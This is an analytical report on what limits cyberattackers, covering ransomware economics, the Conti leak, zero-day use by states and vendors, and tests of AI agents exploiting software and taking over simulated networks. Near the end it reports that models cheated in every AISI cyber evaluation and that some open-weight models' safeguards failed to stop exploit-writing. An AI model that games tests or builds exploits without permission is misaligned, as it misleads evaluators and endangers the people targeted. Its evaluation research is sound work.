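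Attacks that began with a public-facing application rose by 44% in 2025, according to IBM, which explains the rise in two different ways. In its press release, IBM attributes it largely to missing authentication (systems that never ask for a password) and to AI-enabled discovery of flaws. On the report's highlights page, IBM attributes it to attacks on software suppliers. Mandiant agrees that attackers increasingly use AI, but does not consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of it. On this evidence, unpatched systems are a better-supported explanation than AI for the rise up to October 2025. The data end too early to show any effect of the stronger models of 2026.

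### Breaches that would have happened anyway

Even if 31% of breaches began with an exploit, some of those breaches could still have happened without one if the attackers had another way to reach their goals.

In a hypothetical year with 100 breaches, 31 begin with an exploit. Without those exploits, the attackers in 15 of the 31 cases would enter the same company with a stolen password or a deceptive call. In another 10, they would break into a different company, and in the remaining 6 they would have no workable alternative. Removing the exploits would therefore reduce the total from 100 breaches to 94, a drop of 6% rather than 31%.

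If e is the share of breaches that began with an exploit, and s is the share of those attackers who would have succeeded by another route or against another victim, then:

breaches prevented = e × (1 − s)

In the example, s is 25 out of 31, or about 81%. If s were 20%, removing the exploits would prevent about 25 breaches. No breach record includes s, because investigators can establish how an intruder got in but not what the intruder would have done without the exploit.

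The 31% could also be too low, so it is not a reliable upper limit. Some of the 69 breaches that began differently may have depended on an exploit at a later step. Others may have started with a password that someone stole through an exploit elsewhere, or with access bought from a group that had used one.

Indirect evidence suggests that many ransomware crews could switch to buying access. According to Verizon, criminals who sell access typically charged about $700 for an ordinary account in a company's network and $1,300 for an administrator's. The median ransom payment was $139,875. Only 31% of victims paid, so a crew would need to buy access to about three companies for each payment, which at the administrator price would cost roughly 3% of the ransom. Much of this access is logins for remote-work systems. However, some sellers use exploits themselves, and prices would rise if many of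 their customers lost other ways in.

Passwords are also widely available. About 73% of the ransomware victims that Verizon studied had credentials leaked within the year, and half of those had a leak in the 95 days before their names appeared on a criminal group's website. This doesn't show that the leaks led to the attacks. Small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, so most companies would have had a recent one at any time, and many leaked passwords no longer work.

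Other groups would find it much harder to switch away from exploits. In August 2025, criminals used a flaw in Oracle's business software to steal documents from many organisations, and in September they sent out extortion emails. The exploit gave them access to many of Oracle's customers at about the same time, whereas with stolen passwords they would have had to work on each one separately. Mandiant notes that the group FIN11 has repeatedly used a zero-day in a widely used program and then carried out mass extortion.

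A rising exploit share points to attackers switching from other routes to exploits only if the total number of breaches stays level. Suppose there were 100 breaches in the first year, 20 of them through exploits, and the exploit share then rose to 31%. If the total stayed at 100, breaches by other routes fell from 80 to 69. If the total grew by 12%, there were about 35 breaches through exploits and 77 by other routes, so most of the additional exploit breaches added to the total rather than replacing breaches by other routes.

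IBM reports that the number of publicly named ransomware victims grew by about 12% in 2025. That figure covers only one kind of crime, and Verizon warns that gangs name old victims again and invent new ones. Verizon's own count of breaches doesn't show whether breaches became more common either, because it grew partly through wider data collection.

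## How attacker groups differ in skill, time and money

Breach records can list a hobbyist with a downloaded script, a ransomware crew and an intelligence service under the same entry route, although a new exploit would help them by different amounts, depending on what they already have.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND developed its OC scale in 2024 to help AI companies judge how much security they need to protect their models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) uses the same five levels. Each level sets a rough ceiling on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

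| Level | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals, and lower-priority attacks by capable groups |
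| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

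Insiders, such as disgruntled employees, have far less money and expertise than other attackers in OC3, but they start with access that outsiders have to gain. RAND puts them at the same level because defending against them takes a similar investment.

RAND assigns these levels to operations, so one organisation's operations can fall at several levels. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A skilled gang's random attacks count as OC1 or OC2.

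If "several months" means four months and "years" means three years, an OC3 operation takes about 3 person-years of work, an OC4 operation 100 and an OC5 operation 3,000. From OC3 to OC4, labour grows about thirtyfold and the budget tenfold. The definitions are expert judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that states differ from criminals even more in staff than in money.

On RAND's scale every input rises together, but a group can have plenty of money and few skilled people, or the reverse. Such differences matter for finding out what limits a group's attacks. Experts whom RAND consulted agreed more about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed in particular about who has access to large numbers of zero-days, which RAND defines as flaws that neither the maker nor the wider security community has identified. The scale is therefore least certain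 at OC4 and OC5, where secret exploits may matter most.

### Amateurs

An amateur has spare time and free tools but little skill or money. In workshops and interviews with Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts judged that even amateurs (OC1) could feasibly use exposed passwords, exploit badly configured systems and trick people through social engineering. These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes. The ratings are estimates of what attackers could do to steal from AI companies, not counts of past attacks.

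Max Smeets, a scholar of military cyber forces, says in the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that anyone who has taken one hacking course can carry out an untargeted attack. He compares it to smashing the window of any parked car on a dark street and grabbing a handbag. He says hitting a specific target at a set time is more like taking the bag from a particular car while it is moving at 2 pm, which requires planning, tracking and far more skill.

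Amateurs depend heavily on other people's code. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of the cybercrime underground up to the end of 2025, found that unskilled criminals got little use out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. If all published code disappeared, amateurs would probably lose more than anyone else, because they can't write their own. But one more script helps them little unless it lets them break into machines they couldn't break into before.

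For most amateurs, the most likely limit is skill. They can get into a poorly protected machine but do not know what to do next, or how to turn what they find into money. An amateur with a grudge against one well-protected victim is an exception, because the amateur may be unable to get in without a new exploit.

### Inside a ransomware company

The most detailed evidence about criminals comes from Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of 2020 and 2021. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the group's internal chats. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 168,000 of the messages and traced the group's Bitcoin payments.

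Conti divided its work into management, software and infrastructure, access to victims' networks, and negotiation. In one message to the group's leader, a manager called Mango listed his teams and their monthly pay.

| Team | People | Monthly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 |
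| New team | 3 | $4,000 |

These 81 people earned an average of about $1,800 a month. Reverse engineers take programs apart to learn how they work, which helps them write exploits but also evade antivirus software. Even if all 22 reverse engineers and researchers had worked only on exploits, they would have accounted for a quarter of this payroll.

Conti's staff complained of monotonous jobs and had to file daily reports, according to it-sa 365 (2022). When the group advertised jobs on forums at $2,000 a month, readers mocked the pay, and an executive replied that staff could soon earn $5,000 to $10,000. Turnover was high, and human resources was constantly interviewing replacements, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* adds that the group had physical offices and paid bonuses.

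Conti recruited programmers, web developers, designers and system administrators through ordinary Russian job sites as well as criminal forums. Some recruits did not know who they were working for, and asked why their employer paid in cryptocurrency and had no name. Conti was probably short of willing staff if it had to trick people into joining.

### Where Conti's money went

Salaries appear to have been Conti's largest expense. Gray and colleagues traced $31.2 million in spending, of which at least $21.9 million (70%) went to salaries. Another $5.4 million went to addresses that received both salaries and reimbursements, and $3.8 million to addresses that received only reimbursements. Servers, software, exploits and all other purchases therefore made up at most 30% of the total. These figures cover only addresses that appeared in the chats, so they would miss any seller Conti paid through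 other addresses or by other means.

An input can take up most of a budget without limiting output. The way Conti split its ransoms is further evidence about which inputs were scarce. The salaried core group wrote the malware and ran the payment site, while affiliates working on commission broke into networks and usually negotiated with victims. In payments where the researchers could see a split, the core group kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%, so the affiliates usually received about four times as much as the core group.

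Good affiliates seem to have been scarcer than good malware, since the core group could have demanded a larger share if ransomware had been hard to get. But part of the affiliates' share may reward them for a greater risk of arrest.

The core group's finances also look tight. The researchers traced $77.9 million in ransoms to Conti. If the core had kept 20% of every payment, it would have received about $16 million, half of what it spent. It must have kept a larger share of some payments, drawn on money from its predecessor Ryuk, or received ransoms the researchers could not trace. Untraced ransoms are likely, since the analysis firm Chainalysis counted $180 million for 2021 alone.

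Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026) studied who wrote to whom in the Conti ransomware group over its last twenty months (*Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*). The typical user ID sent messages to only two others. Less active participants came and went throughout the period, while the busiest stayed. One person may have used several IDs, and quiet members may have talked elsewhere. Even so, the pattern fits a business in which a few experienced managers coordinate the work and most other staff are replaceable. The US State Department asked for information on five Conti members, all of whom Gray and colleagues identified as technical managers. Their areas included building the ransomware, hiding it from antivirus software, gaining access and negotiating.

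### Buying a way in

Conti needed a steady supply of networks to attack. Brokers who broke into companies worked weekends so the rest of the group had enough victims for the following week, according to Dark Reading's *What the Conti Ransomware Group Data Leak Tells Us*. In one chat, a member known as Mango wrote that he was looking for access for the gang. Other criminals sell access independently. In 2024, Krebs on Security profiled one of them, a veteran Russian hacker known as x999xx who specialises in getting ransomware groups into networks.

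These details are the best evidence in the leak that a lack of exploits could have held Conti back, since an exploit is one way to get into more networks. But Conti cared about access however it was gained. In late 2021, someone using the name JordanConti recruited on a criminal forum for jobs that didn't require finding a flaw. The recruiter wanted people who could get past security software, people who already controlled infected company machines in the United States, and people who could write convincing emails to chosen recipients.

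Access was also cheap compared with labour. Verizon reports a price of about $1,300 for an administrator's account. At that price, one month's pay for Mango's 81 people would have bought more than 100 accounts. The price and the payroll come from different years, but the gap is large. The most plausible limit for crews like Conti is therefore the number of experienced people who can turn access into a ransom, although in some weeks the limit was probably the supply of access.

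Conti was less selective about its targets than its own rules suggest. A senior developer told a colleague that the group did not attack healthcare, but it attacked Ireland's national health service in 2021.

### Criminals who use zero-days

A few criminal groups work very differently. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 90 zero-days that Google knew attackers had exploited in 2025. Google could link only some of them to a particular attacker.

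| Who used the zero-days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including unknown users | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Spy groups linked to China | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| North Korean state groups | Not given | 5 | 0 |
| Groups that want money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Nine zero-days is few compared with the thousands of ransomware attacks each year, and only two of the nine reportedly led to ransomware. But the mass-extortion group FIN11, or groups associated with it, used zero-days in four of the last five years. Mass extortion depends on reaching many companies before a patch exists, so a lack of undisclosed exploits may well be what limits such a group.

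Other criminals may be starting to copy this method. In July 2025 a Russian group that Google calls UNC2165 used a zero-day to get into networks, the first time Google had seen it do so. At least one other group was using the same flaw at about that time. It seems more likely that the two groups bought it from the same seller, or that one got it from the other, than that they found it independently.

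### Sellers of spyware

Commercial surveillance vendors sell spyware, mostly to governments that want to read the contents of particular people's phones. In 2025, for the first time, Google linked more zero-days to these vendors and their customers than to traditional state spy groups. Groups linked to China alone used at least ten, so the vendors' total must have been at least eleven.

A company that sells hacking tools and services has money, skilled engineers and customers who choose the victims. The Atlantic Council (2021) divides what such companies supply into five parts: research into flaws and exploits, malicious software, systems for controlling it remotely, management of operations, and training and support. A government with few hackers can therefore buy both working code and the ability to use it. It is limited by its budget and by whether a vendor will sell to it.

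A vendor most plausibly lacks a reliable supply of exploits. Phone makers keep adding barriers between parts of the system, so an attacker may have to get through several in a row. Charrier and colleagues describe attacks in 2025 that combined three or more flaws. If the phone's maker fixes any one of those flaws, the whole attack fails.

Suppose that each flaw has a 10% chance of being fixed in any given month. A product that depends on one flaw lasts ten months on average. For a product that needs three, the chance of surviving a month is:

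0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

An exploit lasts 3.7 months on average, and the vendor has to find three or four replacement flaws a year to keep it working. More exploits would directly help such a company, because it has nothing to sell without them.

Some parts of a phone are easier to attack than others. A set of malicious images uploaded to a malware-scanning site between July 2024 and February 2025 targeted Samsung's image software, which lacked several standard protections. Attackers needed only one flaw in that software to reach all the photos and videos on a phone. Google does not say who made the images and has not confirmed that anyone used the flaw before the patch.

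### What a state cyber force needs

States have the most money and staff. RAND cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training, and estimates of $400 million to $800 million a year for North Korea. These resources do not guarantee successful operations. More than 40 states have publicly set up military cyber commands, but relatively few carry out damaging or disruptive operations.

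In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) lists five inputs, including exploits, and puts people first because the work requires judgement and invention, which technology cannot supply. Someone has to decide whom to attack, predict how the victim's staff will react and work out whether the attack would serve any political purpose. Wiping an oil company's server, for example, does not by itself change a government's foreign policy.

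Skilled operators are hard to train and keep. In his Hear This Idea interview, Smeets says that some countries expect a six-week course to produce capable operators, while others have concluded that it takes at least a year. Many of the best hackers learned by playing with computers as children, which armies can't easily reproduce in a course. Skills also fade without practice, and some commands may operate only in wartime. The Dutch cyber command has never carried out an operation independently, while Russian units have years of experience on live Ukrainian networks.

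A command that can't practise on real targets needs a cyber range, a simulated network for training and testing. Many European ranges cost a few million dollars, but the US Army is investing about a billion. Smeets considers such ranges one of the best visible signs of what a force can do.

Infrastructure for an attack costs money too. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US election. A state may also spend years mapping networks before an attack. The British agency GCHQ keeps a database of computers used by network engineers around the world, because those engineers have access to many other systems.

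Smeets calls exploits perhaps the least important of the five for a military force. He quotes Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit, as saying that on large networks "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days. Known flaws stay unpatched especially long in industrial control systems, because manufacturers take an average of 150 days to produce a patch and customers may then take much longer to install it. In December 2016, Russian hackers used a known flaw in Siemens equipment during an attack on Ukraine's power supply.

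Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, is famous for its zero-days, but these would have been useless to anyone who did not understand the plant. Stuxnet's alleged makers, the United States and Israel, built a replica of part of the plant with centrifuges from Libya to test the code. A Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped them collect intelligence.

Law and politics can also restrict a state. Leaders who face few legal limits can release destructive software with little concern for where it spreads. According to American University's review of *No Shortcuts*, the book that sets out Smeets's framework, governments under tighter limits prefer attacks on specific targets, which require deep knowledge of the target, custom tools and care to avoid harming others. Another exploit would do little for a command that lacks permission or a plan to act. Lawfare's review of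 the book suggests that states are well organised for some kinds of spying but may lag in working out how to use attacks to reach national goals.

### What 350 campaigns used

While Smeets argues from individual cases, *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) uses a large dataset on advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over a long period, often for a government. The researchers read more than 500 technical reports and blog posts to build it, because programs that extract such data automatically had linked groups to the wrong flaws. The dataset covers 86 groups and more than 350 campaigns from 2008 to 2020, which exploited 118 different CVEs.

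More than half of the campaigns exploited no software flaw at all. Massacci and Di Tizio (2023), in *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?*, report that these groups relied mostly on spearphishing, deceptive messages written for a particular person. Among the campaigns that did exploit a flaw, 77% used at least one that was already public. These two figures set an upper limit on the share of all campaigns that used only unpublished flaws:

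0.5 × 0.23 = 11.5%

That is about 40 of the 350 campaigns. The figure excludes campaigns that combined a public flaw with a secret one, although they may have needed the secret one just as much.

Analysts can study only the attacks that someone has noticed. Massacci and Di Tizio quote a researcher who worries about measuring "dim attackers getting caught" while smarter ones get through. They reply that even very skilled attackers are eventually discovered, as those behind Stuxnet were, so a decade of reports gives a reasonably accurate picture. This only partly answers the worry, because a campaign from 2010 had ten years to be discovered while one from 2019 had hardly any time. Nobody knows how many campaigns will never be discovered.

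### What the average hides about hard targets

Most campaigns are against ordinary targets, so even in a complete record, a low overall share of campaigns that needed a zero-day wouldn't rule out a high share among those against the best-protected targets. Suppose 320 of the 350 campaigns were against ordinary networks and never needed a zero-day. The other 30 were against very well-protected networks, and 25 of those succeeded only because of a zero-day. Zero-days would then have been necessary in 7% of all campaigns but in 83% of those against very well-protected networks.

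Di Tizio and colleagues used the dates of past attacks to estimate how companies with different patching habits would have fared. The estimate covers five widely used programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Acrobat Reader. The odds of compromise would have been 4.9 times as high for a company that waited a month to install each update as for one that installed every update immediately, and 9.1 times as high for a company that waited three months. Even the company that updated immediately would still have been compromised by 14% to 33% of the attacks on these programs.

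Perfect patching would have stopped most of these attacks, but not all. Public exploits are much less useful against a fully patched company, so an attacker needs either an undisclosed flaw or a method that uses no software flaw. The dataset contains many attacks that used no flaw, since spearphishing works even on people whose software is up to date.

The dataset is also getting old, since it ends in 2020 and one of the five programs, Flash Player, no longer exists. Spies have since paid more attention to devices such as firewalls, which rarely run the software that companies use to detect intruders. Just over half of the zero-day use that Google linked to state spy groups in 2025 involved such devices and other security products. Attackers can't send a firewall a deceptive email, so exploits may matter more to these groups now than in 2015.

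### The critique from Ukraine

In 2026, Volodymyr Styran and Denys Yashchuk, two members of Ukraine's cyber security agency, argued that even Smeets gives exploits too much weight. Styran, who blogs as arunninghacker (2026), summarises their work in *Exploits Were Never the Point*. Uren and The Grugq (2026) name their employer in *Between Two Nerds*, a podcast about their paper.

Researchers examined 46 official reports on Russian operations against Ukrainian targets and recorded whether investigators had confirmed the use of an exploit at each stage. In 58% of cases, the attackers got in without one. Exploits were rare after that, and the attackers never used one to keep their foothold, control it from outside or take data. About 16 of the 46 operations (35%) succeeded without any exploit.

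Styran and Yashchuk also surveyed 25 professionals who test companies' networks by breaking into them. They rated the use of exploits at 7.6 out of 10 on average for getting in, and 1.5 to 4.6 for the later stages. Their ratings followed the same pattern as real attacks, but they overestimated how often attackers used exploits by 14 to 55 percentage points, depending on the stage.

Styran argues, against Smeets, that exploits do not belong beside people and organisation as a basic category. They are one way to gain access, along with phishing, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and insiders. He instead lists access as one of three core abilities. The others are control, which means staying in a network unnoticed and moving through it, and analysis, which means understanding the target and its defenders during the operation. The testers considered analysis the most undervalued ability.

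Both sides think governments pay too much attention to zero-days, but they disagree about whether exploits are a separate category or one of several ways in. This matters in practice because a state that lacks exploits but has five other ways in has a gap to fill on the first view and may have none on the second.

An exploit may have played some part in up to 65% of the operations in the Ukrainian figures. If both percentages cover the same operations, 23% of them began without an exploit but either used one later or failed, so exploits may matter more after entry than Styran suggests. The researchers counted only confirmed exploits, and investigators can miss some. Styran also warns that wartime attacks by one country may not resemble peacetime spying elsewhere.

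### Where exploits are most likely to be the limit

Some of the best-resourced groups seem to want more exploits than they have. Charrier and colleagues describe spies linked to China who broke into technology companies in 2025 and took material that may have included source code and development documents, which they could use to look for new flaws in the companies' products. Separate groups linked to China also seem to share exploits more than they used to, and to get them sooner after disclosure. This effort suggests that these groups don't already have plenty of exploits, though a group may also want fresh ones to lower its risk of detection.

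In his interview, Smeets agrees that WannaCry and NotPetya would probably have spread much less without leaked American tools such as EternalBlue. But he adds that in plenty of other cases, attackers have caused serious damage or stolen valuable secrets without a zero-day.

A zero-day can also be useless if the target has installed patches for older flaws. In late 2025, Google obtained an exploit for a SonicWall device that gives employees remote access to their company's network. The exploit combined one undisclosed flaw with two that SonicWall had already patched. An attacker could reach the undisclosed flaw only after getting into the device, which in the attacks Google saw required one of the patched flaws. The combination therefore worked only on devices whose owners had not installed the earlier patches. SonicWall had released one of those patches without a CVE or any announcement,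 so some owners may not have known they needed it.

A lack of exploits most plausibly limits attacks on up-to-date phones and browsers, where makers have removed most of the easy routes. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days that Google tracked in 2025, a historical low. Google sees this as a sign that stronger protection works, but also thinks attackers have become better at hiding. Over the same period, zero-days in operating systems rose from 31 to 39. Some attackers may have switched to other software as browsers became harder to exploit, in which case the shortage of browser exploits changed their methods more than their number of victims.

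A larger supply of exploits would probably lower a spyware vendor's prices before it raised the number of victims. The vendor's customers choose whom to watch, and each needs analysts to read what the spyware collects. A government that already owns the spyware might add few targets, but one that could not afford it before could begin to spy on journalists and opponents whose phones had been out of its reach.

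## Tests of what AI systems can do alone and with people

Breach records and leaked chats show what past attackers used, but nobody can rerun an old attack with one input changed. Tests of AI systems come closer to such an experiment, because researchers choose whether a system starts with a patch, a foothold in a network or a description of a flaw, and then measure how far it gets. Most of the systems are agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, read the results and try again.

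### From a published description to an exploit

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024) tested how much public descriptions of software flaws help an AI agent exploit them. The agent was built on GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, and was tested on 15 disclosed flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when given their CVE descriptions, but only one without the descriptions. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and ordinary vulnerability scanners exploited none.

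For an attacker with an agent like this, the announcement of a flaw is almost as useful as a published exploit. In the Docklane story, such an attacker might have broken in soon after 1 June instead of waiting until a working exploit appeared on 20 June. But the researchers used only flaws they could reproduce, which ruled out closed-source software, including many of the business programs that attackers favour.

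Other sets of flaws were harder. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) cites a test on web applications in which the best systems exploited at most 13% of the flaws. In another test, models crashed the Linux kernel with 56% of the flaws, though a crash is well short of an exploit.

Models have since improved a great deal. Anthropic tested several on 18 CVEs, asking them first to cause a crash and then to turn it into a working exploit. The exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the attacked program should not be able to reach, and fail on the patched version. Claude Mythos Preview, the model used in Project Glasswing, produced proofs of concept much more consistently than the others. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, its lead was hard to see at first because scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests used to compare it with OpenAI's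 GPT-5.5.

### Exploits without an example to copy

The flaw in Heelan's January 2026 experiment was unknown until his own AI agent found it, so the models' training data could not have included an exploit for it. He gave the models six tasks with different protections and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Claude Opus 4.5 solved four. Most solutions took less than an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and $50, or about $150 including the other attempts running in parallel.

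Heelan warned that the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times more complex than his target. The agents also used known gaps in the protections and found no new ways to defeat them. He wanted to see how models would do against V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome.

Four months later, Lee and Brumley published the results of such a test, ExploitBench, which contains 41 V8 flaws reported since 2024. For each flaw, the agent receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch, but no exploit. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one command. Automatic checks then test for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty lines to running the attacker's own code. The table covers five of the nine models and shows the number of flaws for which each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

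| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained partial control inside V8 | Got past V8's internal barrier | Ran the attacker's code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

Mythos Preview's 123 attempts cost about $25,000 in total, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's ability, because some of the flaws are two years old and its training data may have included information about them. The test also runs V8 on its own, while an attacker usually needs a second exploit to escape the browser's outer protections and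 control a Chrome user's computer.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran its own version of ExploitBench with the companies' system-level safeguards switched off. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. These scores are the share of capabilities each model demonstrated, not the share of flaws it exploited. In a later joint assessment with its British counterpart, CAISI (2026) gave another Chinese model, Kimi K3, a score of 32%, although the model produced no exploits that ran the attacker's code. The most capable models in that assessment produced such exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

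### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out an entire cyberattack. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and ends with control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out most of what breach records count as initial access. It mainly covers the work that follows, which takes up most of a ransomware crew's time.

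Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The table also includes results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, and from two assessments in July. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Results published | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
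|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Published accounts differ on some of these scores. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two completions for GPT-5.5, a figure from AISI's first report on the model, while AISI's later post reports three. The difference matters little, because ten attempts give only a very rough estimate of the completion rate. For example, six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

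OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol performed best in AISI's July results, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the July completion rates probably understate what the newest models can do. In September, AISI published a test of whether Astra attacks software suppliers without permission in simulations, but the test did not measure how well it can take over a network.

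AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Progress has been fast on shorter exercises too. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Mythos Preview then solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more on every attempt, so AISI had no tasks long enough to find the model's limit.

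Models also perform better with a larger token budget. In a study of seven older models, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to benefit. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. An attacker with money but few skilled staff can therefore buy some of the work that skilled staff would have done.

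### What happens when someone is watching

The Last Ones network has no security staff and no tools for detecting intruders, and a model is not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI writes that it therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The earlier chain of probabilities gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose a model completes the undefended attack 60% of the time. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and expelling it at each of the 32 steps, the rate falls to:

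0.6 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.12

With a 1% chance of detection per step, it would still be 43%. These detection rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that defenders get only one opportunity per step to notice the agent. An agent that tries ten things before one works would give them more.

Undefended tests can also overstate skill when models cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Real attackers would use any shortcut that works, but a shortcut that exists only because of how someone built the test would not help them elsewhere.

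AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its simulations. Until it publishes results with these defenses, the completion rates are best read as evidence about small, poorly protected companies.

### The software around the model

A test score measures the model together with the software that runs it. This software controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what happens when it gets stuck.

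In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley repeated the test with automatic reminders that told models to submit partial work or keep going. GPT-5.5 then gained partial control through 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. With OpenAI's own coding software, GPT-5.5 produced the only full exploit by any public model, and the average cost per attempt fell from $51 to $10. GPT-5.5 still remained far behind Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits with every kind of software.

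Surrounding software makes a much larger difference to weak models. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) combined a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough for a home computer, with search patterns, a collection of handmade exploits and an automatic crash checker. The system found all nine flaws that they had planted in a program. Without the handmade parts, the model caused no crashes and pointed to the right line of code for only two flaws, so most of the skill had come from the people who wrote those parts.

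Riegler and colleagues also describe AgentFlow, a project in which software automatically improves the tools around a model. Public systems that use the same model score from 20% to 80% on a set of 89 general computing tasks, depending on those tools. AgentFlow used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and a cluster of 192 graphics processors. In seven days it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser.

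These results make it harder to say which attackers will benefit. Well-funded groups can build better software than the testers did and get more from the same model. But once someone publishes good software, amateurs can use it too, much as they now use ready-made exploits.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Companies that run closed models can monitor use and ban customers. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have before any attacker can use a given ability unmonitored.

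AISI measured this delay in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For models released between January and September 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the delay at six to seven months.

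The delay before open-weight models catch up differs by skill, so a single figure can be misleading. Kimi K3, from July 2026, got slightly further through The Last Ones than Opus 4.6 had, which suggests a delay of about five months. But it produced no full exploits on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview, announced three months earlier, had produced 18. The delay for difficult exploits can't be measured until an open-weight model can write them.

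Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. The open-weight models' safeguards did little to hinder the testers. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench.

### People with and without AI

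To measure how much AI helps a particular kind of attacker, researchers have to give AI to some people and withhold it from others. Few have done so, and tests of models alone can't provide this measurement.

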